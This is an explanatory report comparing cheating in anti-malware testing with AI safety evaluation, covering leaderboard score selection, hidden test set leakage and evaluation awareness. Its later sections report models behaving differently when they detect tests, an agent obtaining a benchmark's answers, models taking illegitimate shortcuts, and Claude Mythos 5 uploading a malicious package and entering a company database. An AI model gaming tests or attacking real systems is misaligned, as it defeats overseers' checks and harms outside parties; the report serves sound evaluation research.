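Larch, the invented assistant, had both problems with an old test set. Its developer trained on the prompts, and attackers found a method that the prompts did not cover. Either problem makes the certified product look safer than it is, but the remedies conflict. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training on it, but a secret collection of jailbreaks from 2024 still contains none from 2026. Adding the newest public jailbreaks brings the test up to date, but developers can train on those.

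The malware studies show how to measure the two errors separately. In *EXE-Bench*, no detector had trained on files from 2019 to 2022, so familiarity with the test cannot explain the scores. Any part of the drop due to age comes from programs that changed after training ended. In the middle row of the *TESSERACT* table, the classifiers trained on newer apps and were tested on older ones, and they looked better than they would have in real use.

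A tester of language models could similarly run an old copy of the system against new jailbreaks to see how much the old test set misses. The tester could also give the current system both the old prompts and new requests that use the old jailbreaks. If the system does much better on the old prompts, the developer has probably trained on them.

### Where virus lists are a poor guide

With some work, malware testers can usually agree on whether a file is malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four anti-virus engines flagged it, and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, which were about 13% of the collection they drew on. They also avoided very recent apps, partly because the engines' verdicts take about a year to settle. Once settled, though, a verdict seldom depends on who runs the file.

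Harmful output is harder to label. The same explanation of a toxin may be useful to a student, useless to a novice with bad intentions, and dangerous in the hands of a trained chemist. AISI cautions that when a model complies with a harmful request, this may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Each answer has to be judged, and when there are thousands, testers usually use another AI model to do it. MLCommons uses several such models together. Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders can be fooled, and checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

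AI certificates can also go out of date when the grading changes. If the tester replaces the grading model or tightens the definition of harm, a system's score can change even though the system and the prompts stay the same. Virus testers have a milder version of this problem with the files in the disputed 13%.

The result may also depend on which account the tester uses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. An account that sends thousands of harmful test requests could be classed as higher risk, and the tester would then be testing a stricter product than most customers use.

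When an anti-malware vendor adds a signature for a file, later versions normally keep it, but a new AI model has to learn its refusals through its own training. This is why old jailbreaks worked again on Larch in October. OpenAI reruns earlier jailbreaks against its new models, which would be unnecessary if every fix carried over.

An update can also help a great deal. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. Sol's two results are compatible because a model's own refusals are only one layer of its protection. But AISI notes that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its other defences do not keep up, for example when the attacker and the model communicate in a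 language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

Safety claims that rest on what a model cannot do can expire very quickly. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. A jailbreak that got mediocre hacking advice out of one model may get expert help from its successor. Anti-malware testing has no real equivalent, because a virus does not become more dangerous when a scanner misses it.

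## How did anti-malware vendors tune their products to the testers?

An old test set lets a vendor prepare for files it has already seen. Some vendors went further and altered the product the tester examined. The two best-documented cases became public within a week of each other in spring 2015, and both involved large Chinese companies.

### The engine swap at Qihoo 360

Qihoo 360's anti-malware program had long had middling results in independent tests. Then it tied for first place in AV-TEST's Windows 8.1 ranking, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

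On 30 April 2015, AV-TEST, Virus Bulletin and the Austrian lab AV-Comparatives said in a joint statement that every product Qihoo had submitted to them used a detection engine from the Romanian vendor Bitdefender by default, with Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. As far as the labs could determine, the versions supplied to customers in Qihoo's main markets had QVM on and Bitdefender's engine off by default. The labs' test data suggested that these customers had more false positives and "a considerably lower level of protection", as quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*. Customers could switch engines themselves, but labs usually test products with their default settings because most people don't change them.

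The labs did not say what prompted their investigation. The dispute seems to have started among Chinese vendors over AV-Comparatives' March results. In a forum thread started by anon (2015), another user wrote that Baidu and Tencent were accusing Qihoo of submitting a special version with Bitdefender's engine and no QVM. This is only a forum post, but it correctly described the labs' finding a week before they published it.

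When the labs asked for an explanation, Qihoo admitted that it had turned on detection of cracked software and of keygens, which generate fake licence keys, and had directed the product's cloud look-ups to servers nearer the labs. It confirmed the larger change, the difference in engines, only after several requests. Computerworld reported that the labs had received the software from Qihoo because it was not widely available outside China. The labs might have got the test configuration even if they had downloaded the software themselves, because Qihoo had also posted versions with that configuration on parts of its websites that looked public.

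All three labs revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year. AV-Comparatives also suspended the company from its main public tests for 2015, as the lab's representative wrote in a thread started by c2d (2015).

Qihoo denied manipulating anything. It said it had clearly declared the configuration on submission and had used the other engine "to satisfy lab conditions", according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It called the labs' standards outdated and announced that it would leave their tests. Tom's Guide quoted a longer statement in which Qihoo argued that AV-Comparatives tested for the habits of Western internet users. Qihoo said the lab's definition of malware covered many popular Chinese add-ons, so a domestic product that let them run would look weak. It added that all Chinese vendors modified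 their domestic versions for foreign labs.

Part of this is true, since AV-Comparatives' own report had noted that the product used "the Bitdefender engine but no QVM engine", as a reader pointed out in a thread that FleischmannTV (2015) started. So at least one lab knew which engine it was testing, but it apparently didn't know that Qihoo's Chinese customers got a different one, and Qihoo was slow to admit that. The complaint about add-ons is fair, but it justifies disputing the lab's verdict on those files, not submitting a different engine.

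A later test gives some idea of how much the engine could matter. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* page shows that in October 2017 the company's Total Security 9.2 scored 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine, and 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender. The same page shows that a product labelled "360 AntiVirus (QVM)" scored 5.5 in December 2014, although the labs later found that no submitted product had QVM switched on. Perhaps the label repeated what Qihoo had told AV-TEST. Qihoo's departure was short, at least from AV-TEST, which listed it again in August 2015 with both engines named in the product's title.

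### Tencent and Baidu

During the investigation, Qihoo accused Baidu and Tencent of submitting special versions too. The labs found flags in both companies' products marked with the names of test labs, which suggested that the software might behave differently in those labs' tests. Qihoo's products contained similar flags. But the labs found no evidence that the flags gave a significant advantage, and in some cases they even seemed to be a handicap, according to the text of *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* on MalwareTips. The labs accepted Baidu's and Tencent's reasons for the flags but did not publish them.

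Tencent was cleared of cheating for only four days. The joint statement dealt with protection tests, and AV-TEST had just begun to check its speed tests, which measure how much a product slows the computer down. In iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, Andreas Marx of AV-TEST, co-author of the 2007 WildList audit, explained that Tencent's speed results had improved sharply from one month to the next. The lab found that Tencent's scanner skipped every program in the speed test, recognising each by its file name. Some, like Acrobat Reader, were well known, but others were fairly obscure. The list of exempt programs grew from month to month to match those in the next test. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, the product's performance dropped significantly.

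CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015) reported that Virus Bulletin had found this code in all recent public versions, so customers had it too. Virus Bulletin warned that it could "even degrade the level of protection". A scanner that trusts a program because of its name may also trust malware that uses the same name. The labs revoked Tencent's affected awards for 2015. Tencent may not have needed the code to do well on detection. Softpedia (2015) reported that Tencent had caught 99.6% of the malware in a protection test that March.

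The flags were the only evidence against Baidu. The labs took no action against it and never found that it had gamed a test. This doesn't prove that Baidu did nothing wrong, since Tencent had also passed the first check.

### Five ways to tune a product

Corrons and Zwienenberg (2016) describe many other tricks in *Anti-malware testing undercover*. They worked for the vendors Panda Security and ESET, and got some of their account from testers. Most of the tricks fit into five groups.

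| Way of tuning | Example | Does it break a rule? | How a tester can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special build | A version made only for testers | Yes, if the test requires the customers' version | Obtain a customer's copy and compare |
| Special default setting | Qihoo's choice of engine | Yes, if customers get a different default | Compare settings with copies from the vendor's main market |
| Code that helps only in the test | Tencent's list of exempt programs | The labs treated it as cheating, even in a public product | Rename the test tools and run the test again |
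| Detection of the shared test files alone | A signature for each WildList file | Usually not | Add malware the vendor has not seen |
| Choosing which tests to enter or publish | A private test, published only if the score is good | Usually not | Publish absences along with results |

Vendors can choose default settings that suit a test without any deception. Corrons and Zwienenberg report that a number of well-known vendors give every customer settings chosen for good test scores, and then advise customers to change them for better protection. Some products display this advice as a notification. The tester and the customer have the same product, so comparing their copies would reveal no difference. Running the test again with the recommended settings would show how much protection customers lose by keeping the defaults.

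Some test-only code was cruder than Tencent's. Some products treated everything as malware after finding a number of malicious files in a folder. Others recognised a sample only when its file name matched its hash, because some testers name their files that way. A tester can expose the folder trick by mixing in harmless files, and the naming trick by renaming the samples.

Other behaviour is harder to judge. Some vendors brought back an old practice of scanning the computer during installation, because the scan leaves a record of checked files that makes the product faster in a later speed test. Corrons and Zwienenberg also describe a product that did not flag real malware copied over a network but did flag the EICAR file, a harmless file that most products detect so that users can check their installation. A vendor may reasonably decide not to scan network copies, but flagging only the EICAR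 file makes users believe that the product scans them.

Vendors could also pass tests other than the WildList by recognising their contents. Many testers used Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks, to measure protection against exploits, which are attacks on flaws in legitimate software. A vendor could write simple detections for the toolkit's default attacks and score very well, yet fail against other attacks. Harley (2017), in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, adds that some companies used to flag files they knew to be harmless, because those files were in widely used test collections and ignoring them could lower their scores.

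Readers are unlikely to notice when a vendor avoids a test. One vendor asked for a private test, to be made public only "if we do well". Another threatened to sue if the tester published its results. Virus Bulletin partly remedied this by printing each product's record, including the tests it had missed. *VB100 comparative review on Windows 8.1 Pro 64-bit* (Hawes, 2015) shows that the vendor Arcabit had passed five of the last 12 tests, failed none and stayed out of seven. Arcabit had an innocent reason for the absences, having returned with an all-new product a little over a year earlier. Without the count of absences, readers would have seen only an unbroken run of passes. The same review lists Qihoo and Tencent among the vendors whose submitted products are missing from the results, and gives no reason.

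### Malware supplied by the vendor

A vendor can also influence a test by supplying the malware. Corrons and Zwienenberg warn that a vendor can send a tester harmless files that only its own product flags, so that every competitor appears to miss them. Around 2016 and 2017, the industry argued over a more open practice, in which a vendor gave samples to potential customers and encouraged them to run their own tests.

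Cylance, the vendor at the centre of the argument, used machine learning instead of signatures. Cylance (2017) argued that ordinary tests were circular because they used files that anti-virus programs had already identified as malware, so the big vendors scored 100% while their customers kept getting infected. Cylance made unfamiliar samples by repacking known malware, which changed the hash. It first made them for its own tests, then began sharing them with partners and potential customers.

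Established vendors objected to how Cylance compared products. According to Harley, one of them accused Cylance of switching off important default protections in rival products during a public demonstration. Sophos (2016) also cited a test it had requested from the tester MRG Effitas, in which Sophos blocked 97% of very new malware and Cylance 91%. iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* reported the reply from Cylance's founder, "We don't game tests and never will." Cylance described a test it had arranged itself, in which its product stopped all but 12 of 3,700 samples, but it had not published the full criteria.

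In April 2017, Ars Technica reported on an engineer who had tested security products for a potential customer, using 48 malware samples from Cylance. Cylance's product flagged all 48, and competing products flagged fewer. The engineer became suspicious of nine files, and further testing found malware in only two of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*. The other seven were therefore harmless. A rival that caught all 41 real samples and ignored the seven harmless files would have scored 85%, while Cylance's product would have scored 100% because its seven false positives counted as detections.

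Cylance admitted distributing broken samples, "but only by accident". It said its automated system had sometimes repacked a file that was already packed, which could stop the file from running. The company had since begun to check that each sample worked before sharing it. This explanation is plausible, and Vikram Phatak, head of the testing company NSS Labs, defended Cylance, seeing a problem with its execution but not with its approach. Another of the newer vendors was suing NSS Labs at the time.

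Harley also thought the approach was wrong. If a buyer gets samples from one of the vendors being compared, Harley argued, the results are "hopelessly compromised", even if every sample works. Harley also disputed Cylance's description of ordinary tests, saying that the big independent testers collected their own malware for comparative tests and let vendors check it only afterwards. Harley wrote for ESET, a competitor of Cylance, but a tester who spoke to SecurityWeek anonymously gave much the same account.

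Cylance had a good point about shared lists, as the many perfect WildList scores show. But its solution replaced files that every vendor knew with files that one vendor had chosen. Few buyers could have done much better alone. John Shaw of Sophos thought it nearly impossible for a single customer to run a realistic test with enough samples to be meaningful.

### The testers' countermeasures

Testers can guard against special builds by obtaining the product as a customer would. But after the Qihoo case, AV-Comparatives' representative wrote that nearly all testers already accepted only publicly available versions, and that vendors could still do "various things" with those. Qihoo, for example, had download pages that looked public. Testers therefore need to get their copy where most customers get theirs, and to compare which engines are running as well as the version number.

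Some vendors also refuse to license their products to certain testers. Harley suggests that the tester could then report that the vendor declined. Cylance, a vendor, told Ars Technica in an article that Low (2017) reposted that it had seen testers use pirated software, deliberately old versions and copies without updates.

When testers insist on default settings, vendors can't persuade them to use a more flattering configuration. This works only if customers get the same defaults, which is why the comparison of copies matters.

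Two identical copies of a product can behave differently when part of the protection runs on the vendor's servers. Corrons and Zwienenberg warn that a vendor can recognise a test machine by its licence key or internet address. The vendor could then add detections for that machine alone, or withhold some while the lab tests for false positives. Labs that run their tests in the same order every month make this easier.

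Simon Edwards of SE Labs, a testing company, said in its podcast *Cheating in security testing* (2022) that vendors had secretly put whole teams to work during live tests. SE Labs counters this partly by giving the vendor a schedule and not quite keeping to it. The testers continue after the test appears to have finished, then compare the early results with the late ones. A large difference is grounds for suspicion but not proof. Richard Ford, a former editor of Virus Bulletin's magazine, pointed out in the same podcast that a vendor might tune its service by hand for any new customer's first 30 days.

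### Fraud and ordinary pressure

The 2015 investigations established that two vendors had made test-specific changes. Testers have described other attempts without giving names or numbers. Edwards said that vendors had offered SE Labs money for an award from a fake test. Corrons and Zwienenberg describe a vendor that failed a certification, offered the tester a large sum to grant it anyway, and then obtained a certificate from a different tester. These accounts are evidence that fraud happens, but not of how often. It is probably more common than the proven cases indicate. A sudden jump in Tencent's results exposed its changes, and Qihoo's rivals seem to have exposed the engine swap, so a more careful vendor might have escaped notice.

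The evidence for ordinary pressure from tests is much broader. According to Corrons and Zwienenberg, tests that scan huge collections of inactive malware led vendors to spend three decades adding simple signatures that did little for users. Speed tests affected every vendor. They improved products at first, because older products scanned almost every file a computer opened and slowed it down badly. But a low speed ranking reduces sales, and some vendors felt forced to scan less than they thought safe. Customers got the same product as the tester, so no one was deceived, but that product protected them less well.

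The same pressure can also make users safer. In one project, a researcher and a tester found that malformed emails could hide malware from some products. They warned all the vendors and gave them time to fix the problem before the test. Criminals weren't yet using the trick, so without the test, vendors might have delayed the fix.

Most vendors, and probably nearly all, therefore work on whatever earns points, while outright fraud appears to be much rarer. Tuning to the test may be harder to correct than fraud. A lab can revoke a certificate over a hidden engine swap, but it can hardly punish a vendor for doing well on the lab's own test, so it has to change the test. Corrons and Zwienenberg suggest measuring speed and protection during the same task. A product that skips scanning to save time would then lose points for the malware it lets through.

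## Do AI developers tune to the tests, and can a model tell when it is tested?

When an anti-malware vendor tunes its product to a test, it does so deliberately. AI developers can do the same by training on test material or publishing only their best scores. But an AI model may also behave differently during a test without anyone at the company intending it. A rule against cheating can address the developer's conduct, but it does little about behavior the model learned in training.

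### Publishing the best of many scores

One well-documented case of AI developers working to a test comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by popularity rather than safety. Anyone can submit a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on the site.

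Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be too high. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it contains some luck, and a developer that publishes the highest score is choosing the luckiest version. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be too high by this much:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
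|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Singh and colleagues tried the smallest case on the real site by entering one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true score by chance.

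Real versions differ in quality, so the top scorer also tends to be a better model, and that part of the gain is genuine. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulated the effect, but its figures are hard to use because it puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

The same arithmetic applies to a certificate. Larch, the invented assistant, could pass only if it gave harmful help in response to fewer than 5% of 400 requests. A version with a true rate of harmful help of 6% should fail, but on a random set of 400 requests it would pass about one time in six. A developer that privately tested five such versions, each on a fresh set of requests, would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one pass. If it published only that pass, outsiders would not know about the failures.

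The Arena score that Meta advertised for its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025 came from a special build, an experimental chat version that differed from the model Meta released. LMArena, which runs Arena, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and it denied training on test sets. This resembles Qihoo's engine swap, except that Meta had labelled its version experimental.

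LMArena also disputed *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said any developer could test unreleased models, and it saw no point in publishing scores for models that nobody else could use. Private testing is a normal part of development, and new votes after release should gradually remove the effect of luck from a score. But the site could still print the number of versions tested beside each result, much as Virus Bulletin printed the tests a vendor had missed. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further, by publishing every score permanently and limiting developers to perhaps three private versions at a time.

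### How a hidden test set leaks

Keeping the prompts secret does not fully solve this, because a developer can also learn from the scores. Suppose a tester has 1,000 secret prompts and reports the share that a filter correctly labels as harmful or harmless. A developer submits 400 worthless filters. Each uses a fixed, randomly chosen rule to label any prompt based on its text, so each scores close to 50%. The developer then reverses every filter that scored below 50% and combines all 400 by majority vote.

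After the reversals, each filter is right on about 0.5 + 0.4/√1000, or 51.3%, of the secret prompts. This small advantage adds up over 400 votes, so the combined filter would score about 69% on the secret prompts. It would still score 50% on any other prompts. The developer would have raised the test score without seeing any test prompts or learning anything about harm.

No sensible company would do this deliberately. But in ordinary development, engineers do something similar more slowly when they try changes and keep the ones that raise the score.

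Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015, along with a defence called the Ladder. A leaderboard that uses the Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so small random changes reveal very little. In the same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a method in which the tester returns the score from the developer's own practice data. If the hidden score differs noticeably, the tester instead returns the hidden score with random noise added. Both methods make a hidden test set last longer, though not forever.

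Developers received many of the prompts used on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the site's data. To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained one model with no Arena data and another on a mix that was 70% Arena data. The first had a win rate of 23.5% on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely follow the Arena's, and the second had a win rate of 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. The experiment shows how much a developer could gain by training on the data, but not that any particular company did so.

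Popularity rankings are not safety tests, and developers have a good reason to train on harmful requests, since they want the model to refuse them. The important question is whether the improvement carries over to requests the model hasn't seen. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. It also explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that benchmarks can also mislead if a model's responses depend on signs that it is being tested. A better safety score may therefore mean that a model has become safer, or only that it has become better at recognizing tests.

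### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The simplest way to look for it is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and count remarks such as "this appears to be a test". The rates vary widely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models made such remarks less than 5% of the time in every condition. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts are a minimum, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

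A second method is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and had 12 models classify them. Some questions were direct ("Was the above conversation an evaluation?"), while others were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. For each model, they used the set of up to five questions that worked best on a small sample.

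Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher test-likeness score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. All of these models now have successors, so the best current score is probably higher.

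The choice of "real" transcripts affects the result. In one part of the study, every model judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 most like real use, whatever their topic. Which model produced a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues also treat their figures as an upper limit, since a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. They could not rule out dishonest answers.

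The third method is to examine the model's internal activity, which usually requires the developer's help. *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and breaks down the results by conversational turn. In 6.5% of turns, internal signals indicated that the model was aware of being tested, but its output didn't mention a test. The output mentioned a test in only 1.1% of turns, so anyone relying on the written reasoning would have missed most of the cases.

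The latest figure on test awareness is for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a judging model found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the safety scores for the effect of test awareness.

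### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can notice a test and carry on exactly as before. To see how much could be at stake if it does not, suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of tests and in 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. Suppose also that it gives harmful help 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. The two rates are:

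- in the laboratory, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%
- in real use, 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

The certificate would understate the harm by more than half. If the model gave harmful help equally often whether or not it suspected a test, its awareness would make no difference.

Experiments have produced mixed results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models refused more, and got inflated safety scores, when they remarked on being tested. Awareness may not have caused the refusals, since an obviously artificial request may also be more obviously harmful. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers altered the models' internal signals for awareness, and the models' compliance with harmful requests changed.

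By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved its scores substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was false. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often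 guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

This may help explain the results of a small experiment on Anthropic's models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". That line reveals that there is a test and also hints at what it measures. The hint can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same line only reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which was done in a couple of days, very tentative.

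So the size of the effect depends on the model, and its direction can vary too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes some transcripts in which internal signals indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, and it behaved well without mentioning this. In others, the signals indicated that the model took the environment for a fake one built to test refusal, but it complied anyway. The company looked mainly at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so these examples don't show how common either pattern is.

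*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

### The comparison with evasive malware

Malware analysts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them, so the analyst doesn't see the damage it would do on a victim's computer.

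In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could come to behave in the same way. They consider this plausible when an agent works over many steps, can examine its surroundings with tools, and is under some pressure to appear safe. They do not claim that agents are malicious, and their argument doesn't require an agent to have a lasting goal, because a test becomes unrepresentative as soon as behaviour depends on anything that differs between the test and real use.

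Agents can use their tools to learn about a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web-search test identified the test and obtained its answers.

Aonzo and colleagues recommend that testers list everything an agent could observe about its surroundings, then run the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result. An average would hide bad behavior that appears in only some versions. The agent should work with realistic services, while the tester blocks any action that can't be undone. Testers should treat an agent's attempts to examine the test environment as a warning sign and repeat the tests at unpredictable times after release.

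Reporting only the worst result tends to make an agent look less safe than it is, just as reporting only the best makes it look safer. If an agent is equally safe in ten environments, the worst of the ten results will on average be about 1.5 standard errors worse than its true score. A tester can avoid this bias by running the worst environment again with new tasks and reporting the second result. Aonzo and colleagues argue by analogy and did not test their recommendations. The history of malware also gives no assurance of a permanent fix, because analysts made their sandboxes more realistic and malware authors found better ways to detect them.

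The comparison with anti-virus products is weaker here, because a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. It could learn this from published descriptions of the tests, or from training that rewards high scores. Anti-virus products recognised tests only when someone built that in, as Tencent did with its list of file names, and evasive malware is also written by programmers. An honest developer could therefore sign a statement that its product contains no special code for tests, and the model might still behave differently in one. Testing a copy bought as a customer wouldn't expose the difference either, because the tester and the customer would have the same model.

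Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers remove information about particular tests from their training text. Cam admits that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Removing the information also wouldn't stop a model from recognizing a test that looks artificial.

Researchers can sometimes adjust a model's internal activity during a test so that it behaves as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it detected a test. This is an advantage over testing a sealed anti-virus product, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of the leading commercial models usually lack.

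### Mistaking the real world for a test

Most of the worry about test awareness is that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. In 2026, Anthropic's models instead mistook the real world for a simulation. Four incidents occurred during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

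In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, in which the models seemed to mistake real targets for part of the exercise. In September it revised that explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. To test whether the evidence was too hard to read, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in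 its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading by the original route only when Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

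The replays suggest that the model's stated belief had little influence on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. If so, the model was not simply fooled, and making the difference between tests and reality clearer may not have been enough. The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most replays.

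Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a simulation to check whether newer models had improved. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The original problem therefore remains, because it is hard to know how much of that 30% is recklessness and how much is correct recognition of a harmless exercise.

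Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and should act as if the consequences may be real. If a model did this reliably, its test results would be fairly trustworthy even if it recognised every test. But Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

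## How far apart were laboratory scores and protection in real use?

Anti-malware testers have long faced a milder version of Anthropic's problem, which is that a test can leave out the conditions in which a product fails. Even when no vendor tunes its product to the test, the score comes from a laboratory, while customers ignore warnings, borrow USB sticks and install software by accident. Testers have responded by making their tests more realistic, and a few researchers have measured protection on people's own computers.

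### From stored files to live web addresses

The least realistic method is the static test. The tester puts a collection of malicious files on a disk, has the product scan them, and counts how many it flags. The test is cheap and works with very large collections but, as in the VB100, a product gets no credit for stopping malware after it starts running.

For years AV-Comparatives ran a static test called the File Detection Test. According to its *Malware Protection Tests* page, the lab has since extended the test by running every file that the product failed to detect, with internet access on, to see whether another layer of protection stops it.

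The extra stages can change a score a lot. In March 2026, Panda's product detected 56.1% of the files without an internet connection and 88.2% with one. After the lab ran the files that the product had missed, its protection score was 99.17%, according to figures posted in the MalwareTips thread *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026*. The protection score is closest to what a customer at home would get, while the offline detection rate matters to someone who plugs a USB stick into a computer with no connection.

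A retrospective test measures how a product handles malware that its vendor has not yet seen. The tester freezes a copy of the product on a certain date, collects malware that appears over the following weeks, and runs the frozen copy against it. Marx and Dessmann had suggested this kind of test for the WildList. *EXE-Bench* tested malware classifiers this way over an unusually long period, and nearly all of them did worse on the newer files.

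Cloud look-ups make retrospective tests of commercial products hard to run. A frozen copy that can reach the vendor's servers can use information added after it was frozen, but disconnecting it removes part of its protection and may also change how it scans. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) notes that some products may scan more aggressively offline, and that false positives can rise because the product cannot check files against the vendor's online list of harmless ones.

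The whole-product test is the most realistic of the three. The tester opens a live malicious web address on a computer running the product, as a user might, and records whether the computer becomes infected. The product succeeds if it blocks the address, the download or the running program. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* used 200 such addresses. By the end of May the lab had tested 20 products this way, and seven earned its highest award, according to its press release *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026).

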